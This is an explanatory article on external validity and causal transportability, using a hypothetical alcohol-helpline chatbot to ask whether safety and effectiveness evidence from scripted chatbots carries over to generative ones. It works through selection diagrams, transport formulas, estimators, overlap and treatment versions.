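# When Safety Results from Scripted AI Systems Hold for Generative Ones

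## What does it mean to carry a safety result from one AI system to another?

Evidence that an AI system is safe usually comes from a study of one version of it, with certain users, at a certain time. People then apply the finding to a later version, or to users nobody studied. External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the study that produced it. Psychologists and education researchers developed the concept decades before the first chatbot trials. It matters especially for conversational systems because much of the older evidence comes from systems with fixed replies, while many newer systems compose their own.

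Suppose a charity runs a text helpline for people who want to drink less. Clinicians wrote all 300 of its chatbot's messages and the rules for when to send each one. Researchers recruit 400 people who use the helpline and give half of them the bot and the other half a leaflet. Three months later, 15% of the bot's users are drinking heavily, compared with 25% of the leaflet readers, and the researchers find no harmful advice in the transcripts. A year later, the operator connects a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) so that the bot can answer questions the script didn't cover. The bot keeps its name, and the charity's website still cites the trial. Something similar happened with Tessa, an American chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders.

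Whether the charity can keep citing the trial depends on what changed inside the bot and on what the charity thinks the trial shows. The source is the trial's system, users and setting, and the target is the helpline as it now runs.

### What determines each reply

The makers of a scripted, or rule-based, system either wrote every output in advance or fixed the rules that compute it. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) says these systems typically use keyword matching, decision trees and predefined dialogue paths, and cannot generate content. But a scripted system need not have a finite list of replies. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, picked a keyword out of the user's sentence and put it into a template. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental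 Health Issues* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble with their mother and is asked to say more about her. ELIZA's possible replies could not all be listed in advance, but anyone who had the rules could work out its reply to a given sentence.

A retrieval-based system also sends stored replies, but it picks the best match using techniques that may include machine learning. *Chatbots as a Tool to Scale Mentoring Processes* points out that such a system cannot produce new output. A clinician can therefore read every sentence it might send. It is harder to predict which sentence a frightened user will get, and a harmless sentence can be the wrong one for the moment.

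A generative system composes its outputs from a learned model, so nobody can list them all. It may also answer the same input differently each time. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) add in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that its outputs are hard to trace to its designers' choices about training data, model or interface. A scripted bot's outputs are easy to trace because someone wrote each line.

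Hybrids mix these arrangements. Wysa, a mental health app, began as a rule-based system. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* quotes a description of the app as now using "Generative AI technology in a deterministic framework". The charity's helpline is also a hybrid after its upgrade, so it matters which part produced each message.

The word "chatbot" covers all of these because it refers to what the user sees, a typed or spoken conversation. Researchers also classify these systems inconsistently. Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong (2026), in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, gathered fourteen reviews and found that one team of reviewers had classed the therapy app Woebot as retrieval-based while another had classed it as AI-driven. Both labels are defensible, since retrieval can involve machine learning without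 generating anything. Only four of the fourteen reviews specified which AI technology the chatbots used. Du and colleagues also complain that most meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies) group the different technologies together. In the favourable reviews that *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* surveys, most of the "AI chatbot" interventions were retrieval-based. A reader who assumes that the finding "AI chatbots reduce distress" is about language models is therefore relying on evidence that came mostly from other kinds of system.

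### What a trial establishes

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) defines an effect as the difference between what happened to people who received a treatment and what would have happened to them without it. If $Y_i(1)$ is caller $i$'s drinking with the bot and $Y_i(0)$ is the same caller's drinking without it, the causal effect for that caller is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Nobody can observe both terms, so researchers estimate the average difference over a group.

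Comparing people who chose the bot with people who did not can easily give a misleading estimate of its effect. Callers who seek out a chatbot may already be more determined to cut down. Determination would then make people more likely both to use the bot and to drink less, so the bot would look effective even if it did nothing. This is confounding, in which a common cause produces an association that an observer mistakes for an effect. A randomised trial deals with it by assigning the treatment by chance, so that the two groups are similar on average in all traits, including those nobody thought to measure. The bot therefore caused the helpline trial's gap of ten percentage points, apart from any part due to chance.

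In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) separated two questions about such a result. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this experiment. External validity concerns which populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to. They thought external validity could never be settled completely. Random assignment protects internal validity but does not by itself improve external validity, because tossing a coin to assign 400 callers provides no information about any caller or bot outside the trial.

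Shadish and colleagues also argue that validity belongs to inferences, not to designs or methods. On this view, the phrase "a validated chatbot" is imprecise. The helpline trial strongly supports the inference that the script helped its callers, but the same data may give very little support to the inference that the current bot helps current callers.

Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, put both kinds of error into one equation:

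$$\hat{\delta}_S = \delta_P + b_{S1} + b_{S2} + b_P + b_V$$

The left side is the difference that researchers measure between the two groups in their sample. $\delta_P$ is the effect they want to know, in the target population. The next two terms are failures of internal validity. $b_{S1}$ arises when the groups differed from the start, and $b_{S2}$ when the people who got the treatment respond to it differently than the others would have. Randomisation removes both but leaves $b_P$, the error from studying a sample unlike the target population, and $b_V$, the error from studying a treatment or an outcome other than the one of interest.

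In the helpline trial, the measured difference was −10 points. If the upgraded bot would lower heavy drinking by only 4 points among the same callers, then $\delta_P$ is −4, $b_V$ is −6, and the other terms are zero. The trial was faultless, yet it overstates the target effect by 6 points, more than half of the measured difference. A closer look at the trial's data would not reveal the error, because no one in the trial received a generated answer. Findley and colleagues conclude that errors of external validity can do as much harm as errors of internal validity, which is consistent with the equation.

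### Where source and target can differ

Campbell and Stanley's list of populations, settings, treatments and measurements became, in the hands of the psychologist Lee Cronbach, the acronym UTOS: units, treatments, observations and settings. Shadish and colleagues took it over, often writing "outcomes" for "observations". Units are whoever or whatever receives the treatment, here the callers. For the helpline the comparison might run like this:

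| | Source: the trial | Target: the helpline now |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Adults who volunteered for a study | Anyone who opens the page, including teenagers |
| Treatments | 300 stored messages | The same messages plus generated answers |
| Outcomes | Heavy drinking after three months | Harmful advice in any conversation |
| Settings | Research staff read the transcripts | Nobody reads the transcripts |

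Cronbach wrote utos in lower case for the units, treatments, outcomes and settings that a study sampled, UTOS in capitals for the domain the researchers were asking about, and *UTOS with a star for those they had not observed directly. The generated answers are a starred treatment, so recruiting another thousand callers to the original trial would have made its estimate more precise without providing any data on those answers.

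A change of this sort can matter even when the treatment keeps its name and purpose. Shadish and colleagues give an example from the 1990s, when a Boston team reported that a drug, Endostatin, shrank tumours by limiting their blood supply. Other respected laboratories could not reproduce the effect, even when the Boston team sent them the drug. They succeeded only after visiting Boston to learn how to make, transport and store the drug, and how to inject it at the right place, depth and angle. The effect had depended on details that its discoverers did not know were important. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that in AI, where products change quickly, a single study is informative about a specific configuration and should not count as evidence about the effects of AI in general.

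Studies of scripted and generative systems can measure different outcomes without anyone noticing, because researchers tend to measure what each kind of system makes easy to measure. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* reports that rule-based screening bots did well on questionnaire consistency and user acceptability, while generative ones did well on sensitivity and specificity, the shares of ill and healthy people, respectively, whom a test classifies correctly.

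Findley and colleagues add time and mechanisms to the list and warn that differences can interact. A survey result might hold in a later year with the same measure, or in the same year with a new measure, but fail when both change. Similarly, the old script might have suited teenagers and the generated answers might suit adults, but the generated answers might still not suit teenagers. So checking the dimensions one at a time is not enough. A list of differences also doesn't show which of them affect the result. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim devised selection diagrams for this problem, which are causal graphs that mark where the source and target may differ.

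### Five things "safe" can mean

Evidence supports a particular claim for a particular use, as Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue. Their example is an AI system that detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Good evidence supports that task. Whether the system should guide referrals in a given clinic needs further evidence. The word "safe" runs several claims together in much the same way. Someone who calls the helpline's bot safe, or unsafe, could have any of these in mind:

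1. The bot can fail in a certain way. It can, say, advise a heavily dependent drinker to stop overnight, which may bring on seizures.
2. The bot fails in that way in a certain share of conversations.
3. The bot never fails in that way.
4. On average, people who use the bot do better than they would have done without it.
5. The bot cannot fail in that way, because of how its makers built it.

A single transcript proves that a failure can happen. Shadish and colleagues note that social scientists may likewise run an experiment only to show that an effect is possible, without expecting to find it widely. To apply the claim to another system, we need reason to think that the cause of the failure is present there too. For example, a scripted bot may miss a plea for help because the caller misspelt a keyword, but a language model may well not have this fault.

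Claims about frequency need more, and a little notation shows why. Let $P(x)$ be the share of conversations in which a caller sends message $x$, and $f(x)$ the probability that the bot's reply to $x$ is harmful. The failure rate is

$$r = \sum_x P(x)\, f(x)$$

For a scripted bot at a given point in a conversation, $f(x)$ is either 0 or 1, because the same message always brings the same reply. For a generative bot, it can be anything in between. New callers change $P$, and the charity could correct the old rate for that using a log of what they type. The log would not help it correct for a new system, which changes $f$.

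The claim that a failure never happens is universal, like the claim that all swans are white, which Shadish and colleagues use to explain Karl Popper's account of scientific testing. No number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. Similarly, the trial's clean transcripts can't prove that the failure never happens in the target system. Supporting that claim would require covering everything the target could produce. Reviewers can do this by reading when a system consists of 300 messages and the rules for sending them, but not when its possible outputs can't be listed.

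Most chatbot trials are designed to measure average benefit. Du and colleagues pooled trials of rule-based chatbots and found that they reduced depression by 0.266 standard deviations relative to control groups (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.512), a small effect. An average can be favourable even when some people get worse. The helpline's ten-point gain would not show that the bot had harmed a handful of callers. But an average effect can persist when the wording of replies changes a good deal, provided that whatever helped the original users is still there and the new users respond to it in much the same way.

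The claim that the bot cannot fail in a given way rests on its design and needs no trial participants. The bot can send only stored messages, and none of them recommends stopping overnight, so it cannot give that advice. This argument is narrow, since a stored message sent at the wrong moment may do another kind of harm. But it holds for teenagers as well as adults, and whether or not anyone reads the transcripts, as long as both premises are true. When the operator connected the language model, the bot was no longer limited to stored messages, so the guarantee ended that day, even if the model has never given the dangerous advice.

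## Under what formal conditions does a causal result hold in a new setting?

The people who use a chatbot after a trial always differ somehow from those who used it during the trial, but most of the differences don't matter. In *External Validity: From Do-Calculus to Transportability Across Populations*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) set out the assumptions under which a result carries over to a new setting, and a formula for adjusting it where necessary. They complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", and that the older literature mainly lists threats to a result.

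Their theory is easiest to follow when the bot stays the same. Suppose a second charity has compared its alcohol helpline's scripted bot with a leaflet in a randomised trial, and will never change the script. A hospital wants to offer this bot to its outpatients, so only the people and the setting differ.

### Graphs and interventions

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it directly affects. The helpline graph has three variables: $Z$ is how severe a person's drinking is at first contact, $X$ is whether they get the bot or the leaflet, and $Y$ is whether they are drinking heavily three months later. Arrows run from $Z$ and $X$ to $Y$. Another runs from $Z$ to $X$ because, outside a trial, the severity of people's drinking influences whether they seek out a chatbot. Omitting an arrow from $X$ to $Z$ assumes that the bot cannot change how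 much someone drank before using it.

Each variable in the graph has an equation that computes its value from its causes and from background factors outside the graph. Using the graph doesn't require knowing these equations. The do-operator, written $do(x)$, represents an intervention that replaces the equation for $X$ with the fixed value $x$ and leaves the other equations unchanged. So $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the share of people who would drink heavily if everyone got option $x$, whereas $P(y \mid x)$ is the share among those who happen to have chosen it.

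These can be very different. Suppose the bot works like this:

| Severity at first contact | Drinking heavily after the bot | Drinking heavily after the leaflet | Benefit of the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| High | 48% | 50% | 2 points |

Suppose 80% of callers are low-severity and, when callers choose for themselves, a fifth of the low-severity callers and four fifths of the high-severity ones choose the bot. Then 29% of the bot's users end up drinking heavily, against 22% of the leaflet's readers, so the bot looks harmful. But if everyone got the bot, 17.6% would drink heavily, against 26% if everyone got the leaflet, a benefit of 8.4 percentage points. The trial estimates this second pair of figures because it assigns callers by coin toss, which removes the arrow from severity to choice.

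### Marking where two populations differ

$P$ denotes probabilities in the source and $P^*$ denotes those in the target. A selection diagram is the causal graph that the two share, with extra nodes, labelled $S$, pointing to each variable whose mechanism may differ between them. A variable's mechanism is its equation together with the background factors that feed it. Omitting an $S$ arrow is a stronger claim than including one, because it assumes that the mechanism is the same in source and target. If $S$ pointed to every variable, the trial would be no help with the hospital. Moving from source to target means setting $S$ to its target value, $s^*$, so that $P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid do(x), s^*)$.

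Pearl and Bareinboim call a causal effect transportable if, in every model that fits the causal diagram, its value in the target setting follows uniquely from experiments and observations in the source setting and observations in the target. Because this must hold in every such model, the conclusion doesn't depend on equations that are unknown.

Some differences are harmless under this definition, however large they are. Hospital patients may be much keener on chatbots than the charity's callers, which puts an $S$ arrow into $X$. But the trial set $X$ independently of its usual causes, so a difference in who would choose the bot does not change the bot's effect.

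The standard theory also assumes, as *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) states, that source and target have the same variables, the same graph and the same meaning for the intervention. A language model sold under the old bot's name would not meet this requirement. The basic diagram also assumes that people don't affect one another, though *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) extends it to people whose treatment affects their neighbours.

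### A background trait differs

At the hospital only 30% of patients are low-severity and 70% are high-severity. If nothing else relevant differs, the diagram has a single $S$ arrow, into $Z$. The effect in the hospital then follows in four lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P^*(y \mid do(x)) &= P(y \mid do(x), s^*) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z, s^*)\, P(z \mid do(x), s^*) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P(z \mid do(x), s^*) \\
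&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)
\end{aligned}
$$

The opening line restates what $S$ means, and the next splits patients by severity, which is ordinary probability. Then $s^*$ drops out of the left-hand factor. This step needs a condition that Pearl and Bareinboim call S-admissibility:

$$(Y \perp S \mid Z, X) \text{ in the diagram without the arrows into } X$$

In words, once we know a person's severity and what they received, knowing whether they came from the helpline or the hospital tells us nothing more about their later drinking. This is true here because the only remaining route from $S$ to $Y$ runs through severity, and conditioning on severity blocks it. The last line relies instead on the missing arrow from $X$ to $Z$. Since the bot cannot change prior severity, $do(x)$ does not change the distribution of $Z$.

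The result is a transport formula. For the hospital, it gives a heavy drinking rate of 36.6% with the bot (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 48%) and 41% with the leaflet (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 50%). The benefit is 4.4 percentage points, little more than half the trial's 8.4, although the bot helps each kind of person exactly as much as before. Demographers have reweighted figures like this for a century, and Pearl and Bareinboim contributed the condition that shows when doing so is correct.

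If hospital patients also live alone more often, and living alone makes drinking worse, severity is no longer S-admissible by itself and the charity must measure living arrangements too. But S-admissibility can be stricter than the question requires. Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting*, point out that estimating just the difference in risk requires adjusting only for traits that change this difference and are distributed differently in the target. If the bot cut heavy drinking by 8 percentage points at every severity, it would do the same at the hospital, even though the share of patients drinking heavily would differ. But a causal graph can't show whether a trait changes the size of an effect, so this shortcut requires knowledge from outside the graph.

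### Only the sign of a trait differs

Suppose instead that nobody can observe severity directly. The helpline and the hospital both use a questionnaire, and $Z$ is now a person's score on it. Severity influences later drinking, but the score only reflects severity and has no influence of its own. In the trial, 20% of people scored high, compared with 70% at the hospital. Reweighting by score gives 4.4 points again.

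This time, though, a hospital nurse explains to every patient what counts as one drink before they fill in the form. Many mild drinkers then report more drinks and score high. True severity is still split 80/20, as it was in the trial. The $S$ arrow now points to the score alone, and the right transport formula is the simplest possible:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid do(x))$$

The bot's benefit at the hospital is 8.4 points, and the careful-looking adjustment has introduced an error of 4 points.

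The reason is the path $S \to Z \leftarrow \text{severity} \to Y$. Both $S$ and severity have arrows into $Z$, which makes $Z$ a collider on this path. A collider blocks a path unless we condition on it. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but once we know that at least one coin landed tails, learning that one landed heads tells us the other landed tails. Similarly, a high score means something different in the hospital than in the trial. If the score tracked severity perfectly in the trial, high scorers there gained 2 points from the bot. The hospital's high scorers are the 20% of patients with severe drinking plus another 50% without it, so they gain (20 × 2 + 50 × 10) / 70, or about 7.7 points, on average.

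So adjusting for one more variable can make a valid inference invalid. The hospital can't tell from the scores which situation it is in, because the split is 30/70 in both. Pearl and Bareinboim point out more generally that any joint distribution of $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ that fits the proxy graph also fits the graph in which $Z$ is a real cause. To choose between the graphs, someone has to know about the nurse, and how people get such knowledge is a separate problem.

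### People respond differently along the way

In their third standard case, $Z$ lies between treatment and outcome. Suppose the bot prompts people every evening to keep a drinking diary, and $Z$ is whether they do. In a new set of figures, 60% of the trial's bot users kept a diary. After three months, 10% of those who kept one were drinking heavily, compared with 20% of those who didn't, which makes 14% of bot users overall. No one in the leaflet group kept a diary, and 24% of that group drank heavily, so the bot's benefit was 10 percentage points.

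Some hospital patients have already found the bot for themselves, and only 20% of them keep the diary. The $S$ arrow points to $Z$ again, but $Z$ now depends on $X$, and the formula changes:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P^*(y \mid do(x)) &= \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid do(x)) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid do(x)) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z \mid x)
\end{aligned}
$$

With the bot, 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18% of patients would drink heavily, so the benefit falls from 10 percentage points to 6. Using $P^*(z)$ here would be wrong because it includes patients who never had the bot and so had no prompts to follow.

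S-admissibility justifies the middle line, and it is much easier to violate here than it was for severity. Suppose determined people both keep diaries and drink less, and nobody has measured determination. Diary-keeping is then a collider on the path from $S$ through determination to drinking, and splitting people by diary-keeping opens that path. The last line also requires that no hidden factor influences both who uses the bot and who keeps a diary. Patients who sought out the bot may well be more likely to keep diaries anyway, in which case 20% is too high for patients in general.

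Pearl and Bareinboim note that a second experiment makes this further condition unnecessary. The hospital could give the bot to a random group of patients and record only their diaries, which yields $P^*(z \mid do(x))$ directly and takes weeks instead of months. But this experiment would not help with the hidden determination, because the trial's comparison between diary-keepers and others would still be a misleading guide to the hospital.

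### When no formula exists

Larger graphs need a more systematic method. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules, which drop an observation from an expression, exchange an intervention for an observation, or drop an intervention. Each rule applies when the graph has a certain independence. The derivations above used all three. We dropped the observation $s^*$ because of S-admissibility, exchanged $do(x)$ for $x$ because there was no confounding, and dropped $do(x)$ because there was no arrow from bot to severity. The aim is an expression in which no factor contains both $do$ and $s^*$, since such a factor would require an experiment in the target. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) sets out the three standard cases this way.

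*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives an algorithm that determines whether a causal diagram permits a formula for the effect in the target, $P^*(y \mid do(x))$. The algorithm breaks the effect into factors and tries to obtain each one either from the source's experiments or from observations of the target. The paper proves that any formula the algorithm returns is correct. It also proves that the algorithm is complete, meaning that when it finds no formula, none exists under that diagram. The algorithm fails only when the diagram contains a particular pattern of arrows and hidden causes. For any such pattern, there are two models that match on all the available data but differ in the target effect.

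The smallest example has $X \to Y$, a hidden cause of both, and an $S$ arrow into $Y$. In the helpline case, suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether each person prefers the bot or the leaflet, and everyone outside a trial gets what they prefer. The charity's callers drink heavily exactly when they get the option they didn't want, so none of them drink heavily when free to choose, but half of each arm does in the trial. At the hospital, everyone chooses freely and all the patients drink heavily.

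Hospital patients may drink heavily exactly when they get what they wanted, or they may all drink heavily whatever they get. Both explanations fit every observation and experiment so far, and even a trial of a million callers would not help to choose between them. But if the hospital gave the bot to everyone, half would drink heavily under the first explanation and all of them under the second.

This kind of impossibility depends on the diagram and the data. Measuring the hidden preference or finding a good reason to delete the $S$ arrow could make a formula available. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their results as a worst-case analysis because they allow every variable to change the size of the effect. Assuming that effects add up, for instance, can justify further inferences.

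### From formula to estimate

A transport formula contains exact probabilities, but a charity with 400 trial participants and a spreadsheet of patients has to estimate the treatment's effect from limited data. The tutorial *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) lists five conditions for such an estimate. Three concern the trial itself, and a well-run randomised trial of a well-defined treatment should meet them. Randomisation does not guarantee the other two. One is that people with the same measured traits have the same average outcomes under each treatment in the trial and the target population, which plays the role of S-admissibility. The other is that everyone in the target population has some counterpart in the trial.

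Weighting makes the trial sample resemble the target by giving each participant a weight equal to the inverse odds of being in the trial, given their traits. If the trial and the hospital sample both contain 400 people, a low-severity participant counts as 30/80 = 0.375 of a person and a high-severity one as 70/20 = 3.5. The 80 high-severity participants then account for 70% of the total weight. By a standard rule of thumb from survey statistics, the weighted trial is about as informative as an unweighted one with 156 people.

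In outcome modelling, analysts use the trial to fit a model $g_x(z)$ that predicts the outcome under each option $x$ from a person's traits $z$. They then apply the model to every hospital patient and average the predictions. With only two severity groups, this gives the same 4.4 points as weighting. The two methods can disagree when there are a dozen traits, because each depends on a model that may be wrong.

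A doubly robust estimator combines them. For option $x$ and $n^*$ target patients, it is

$$\hat{\mu}(x) = \frac{1}{n^*}\left[\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{target}} g_x(z_j) \;+ \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{trial arm } x} w_i \bigl(y_i - g_x(z_i)\bigr)\right]$$

where $w_i$ is the inverse-odds weight divided by the chance of assignment to that arm. The left-hand sum is the outcome model's prediction, and the other corrects it by the errors that the model made in the trial. If the outcome model is right, its errors average out to zero under any weights. If the weights are right, the correction removes the model's bias. In large samples one correct model is therefore enough.

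Dahabreh and colleagues compared these methods in simulations where a trait that strengthened the effect also made people more likely to join the trial. The true effect was about 0.92, and with 200 participants out of 2,000 people, the unadjusted trial result was too high by 0.77. All the adjusted estimates were close to correct on average, but their variances were 0.08 for outcome modelling, 0.15 to 0.26 for the doubly robust versions and 1.1 to 4.5 for weighting. Every model in these simulations was correctly specified, which favours outcome modelling in particular. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport* (2022) reports that no estimator did well when the trial made up 2% of a target population of under 30,000, which means fewer than 600 participants.

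The tutorial also applies the methods to a heart-surgery trial whose investigators followed the eligible patients who declined to take part. Among the 731 randomised patients, surgery lowered the ten-year risk of death by 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.7 points lower to 2.7 higher. For the 955 who declined, the estimated reductions ranged from 1.3 to 1.9 points. The two groups had similar traits, so one would expect a small adjustment.

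A harder test is to predict a result that is already known. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, used two projects in which many laboratories had repeated the same psychology experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites. They adjusted one site's estimate for traits such as age, gender, education and political ideology, then compared it with another site's estimate. Their 95% intervals contained the other site's estimate less than 95% of the time, and sometimes less often than intervals calculated without adjustment. They also cite a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in measured traits explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

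This suggests that the traits researchers usually record are seldom S-admissible. The transport formula still holds, because it is a theorem. Jin and colleagues also found that, on a standard scale, the unexplained shift was usually no larger than the shift in measured traits, so the measured shift gives some idea of the size of the unexplained one. They restrict this finding to settings like theirs, where every site tried to copy the same study, and warn against applying it when recruitment changes. That warning applies to the move from helpline to hospital, which changes recruitment.

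### When the trial lacks a whole group

Overlap, which statisticians also call positivity, requires that $P(z) > 0$ wherever $P^*(z) > 0$. Webster-Clark and colleagues note that this condition is one-directional. The trial must include every kind of person the hospital sees, but it may also include others. Overlap concerns only the traits needed for S-admissibility, so a trial can be confined to one city if, given those traits, the city makes no difference.

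The two conditions are hard to meet together. Adding traits makes S-admissibility more believable, but ten yes-or-no traits already allow 1,024 combinations, and a trial of 400 people must leave most of them empty. A larger trial would fill some of these combinations, but not those its entry rules exclude.

Suppose the charity had excluded high-severity callers for their own safety. The term $P(y \mid do(x), z)$ then has no value for 70% of the hospital's patients, and each estimator fails in its own way:

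- Weighting has no high-severity participants to weight up. With weights that sum to the size of the target sample, it gives the low-severity benefit, 10 points, as the answer for the whole hospital.
- An outcome model will still produce predictions for high-severity patients, by extending whatever trend it found among milder drinkers. The prediction depends on the shape of the curve that the analyst chose, and no trial data can check it.
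- The doubly robust estimator has no errors from high-severity participants with which to correct the outcome model. In that group it is no longer doubly robust, and inherits the model's guess.

*Overlap Violations in External Validity* (Huang, 2024) gives the error when the estimate covers only the groups that the trial represents. The error is the share of the target population missing from the trial, multiplied by the difference in effect between the represented and the missing people. Here that is 0.7 × (10 − 2) = 5.6 points, so the charity would report 10 points when the true effect is 4.4. Collecting more data on each participant's traits would not reduce the error.

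Huang's example is an experiment in northern Uganda in which cash grants raised vocational training by 337 hours. Reweighting to the region's population lowered the estimate to 207 hours. But everyone in the experiment had completed an application and passed a screening, which many people in the region could not have done. Huang calculates that the training effect would fall to zero if such people made up 37% of the population and their absence from the experiment accounted for 37% of the variation in effects. The effect on earnings would fall to zero if both figures were 18%.

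Researchers can respond in several ways, each with a drawback. They can restrict the target to people like those in the trial, but the hospital would then learn only about its mild drinkers. If they instead assume nothing about the missing group, the benefit for the whole hospital could lie anywhere between −67 and +73 points. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) separates well-represented, underrepresented and unrepresented people, applies weighting to the well-represented, and varies explicit assumptions about the others. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, fill the gap with a simulation model built on outside knowledge. This worked in their tests, provided they had chosen the simulation model well.

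A second study may supply the missing information. Pearl shows how to derive the effect in a target setting by combining parts from different studies, as long as each part is transportable from its own study. A trial among severely dependent drinkers could supply what the charity's trial lacks, provided both trials tested the same bot.

Most work of this kind is still methodological. In *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025) found 64 studies that had transported an effect by December 2024, and only 20 of them aimed to answer a practical question. In *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a framework that the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology has endorsed, Adamson, Liu and colleagues (2026) advise researchers not to attempt the analysis when they cannot reasonably expect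 S-admissibility or overlap to hold. Where the gap is too large, they suggest collecting new data in the target population. For the hospital, that would mean studying the bot among its own high-severity patients.

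## What changes when the AI system is replaced rather than its users?

The hospital could adapt the trial's result to its own patients because they would use the same bot as the trial's callers. The charity's callers may be just like those in the trial, but because the charity connected a language model to its helpline, they now also get replies that the trial didn't test.

Adjusting for differences between callers can't account for a change of bot. The usual methods align the relevant traits of two populations, as *Use of transportability methods for real-world evidence generation* explains, but what the bot writes is not one of those traits. If the callers' traits haven't changed, every trial participant gets a weight of 1, and the adjusted benefit is the ten percentage points that the trial found. It would still be ten points if the language model told every caller to stop drinking overnight.

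The charity could treat the bot's version as one more trait, but then overlap fails completely, because nobody in the trial received a generated answer. Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026) describe a similar gap in tests of AI products in *From More to Better*. A two-week experiment on a coding assistant might cover routine debugging, while users later adopt it for moving old code to new platforms. Reweighting cannot estimate the effect on a task that the experiment left out.

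### One name, several treatments

Every estimate from a trial relies on consistency, the assumption that a person who got treatment $x$ had the outcome they would have under $x$:

$$Y_i = Y_i(x) \quad \text{if } X_i = x$$

The consistency assumption can fail, even though it looks like a tautology. It treats $Y_i(x)$ as a single value, which is right only if every way of giving person $i$ the treatment would lead to the same outcome. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* therefore lists "no hidden versions of treatment" among the things that consistency implies. When the assumption fails, researchers are "comparing different treatments under the same label", according to *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*.

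Surgery is the main example that VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use. Surgeons differ in skill, so "surgery" covers as many treatments as there are surgeons. They write $Y_i(x, k)$ for person $i$'s outcome under version $k$ of treatment $x$. The versions can count as one treatment if

$$Y_i(x, k) = Y_i(x, k') \quad \text{for every person } i \text{ and all versions } k, k'$$

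This condition, treatment variation irrelevance, applies to one outcome at a time. Two builds of the helpline's bot might have the same effect on every caller's drinking after three months, even though only one sometimes frightens people into hanging up. A trial of one build would then be evidence about the other's effect on drinking, but not about its effect on hang-ups.

A trial can give a meaningful answer even when versions matter, because it averages over the versions that its participants received. Suppose the charity had tested two builds and assigned them at random. One lowered heavy drinking by 10 percentage points and the other by 2, and three quarters of the bot's users got the better build. The trial's overall benefit was 8 points, and researchers could estimate this without knowing who had which build. But if the charity then gives everyone the worse build, the benefit is 2 points.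 In general,

$$\text{effect in the target} = \sum_k p^*(k)\, \delta_k$$

where $p^*(k)$ is the share of the target's users who get version $k$ and $\delta_k$ is that version's effect. VanderWeele and Hernan prove several results of this type, which require a well-defined outcome under each version. They also require that, among people with the same measured traits, those who got one version be comparable with those who got another. For the generated answers, the trial provides no $\delta_k$ at all.

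In a hybrid system, it is hard to fairly compare callers who get scripted answers with callers who get generated ones. The upgraded helpline uses a generated answer only when the script has none, so unusual and desperate questions go to the language model more often. Callers who received generated answers would then do worse than the rest even if those answers were just as good, so comparing the two groups in the helpline's logs would make generation look worse than it is.

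*Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011), by the same two researchers, applies this reasoning to treatments that people can carry out in many ways, such as "prevention of obesity". In a simpler case, a programme that gets inactive people to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day might have them all do exactly 30, or might have them exercise for as long as similar people who are already active. Both programmes fit the description, but there's no reason to expect them to prevent the same number of heart attacks. "Giving callers a chatbot" is at least as loose a description.

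Pearl had objected to part of this approach in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*. He argues that consistency is a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals, and that it holds even where versions have different side effects. He wants researchers to show those side effects in the causal graph instead of inventing notation for them. Pearl and Bareinboim later called the analysis of compound treatments a special case of their own theory, citing a 2011 paper by Maya Petersen. The dispute is mostly about where to write the assumption down. On either view, researchers still have to know whether two builds affect callers alike, which neither the theorem nor the notation establishes. But Pearl's advice is useful because it suggests adding whatever differs between the builds to the graph as a separate variable.

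### When a changing system is still one treatment

A trial of a generative bot can be meaningful even though the bot may answer the same question differently each time. A lottery with fixed odds is a well-defined treatment, and VanderWeele and Hernan note that results like theirs would still hold if chance determined the version that a person received. If the charity freezes the model, its instructions and its settings, the bot's replies still vary but the probabilities behind them don't. A trial of the frozen bot estimates the average effect of replies drawn with those probabilities.

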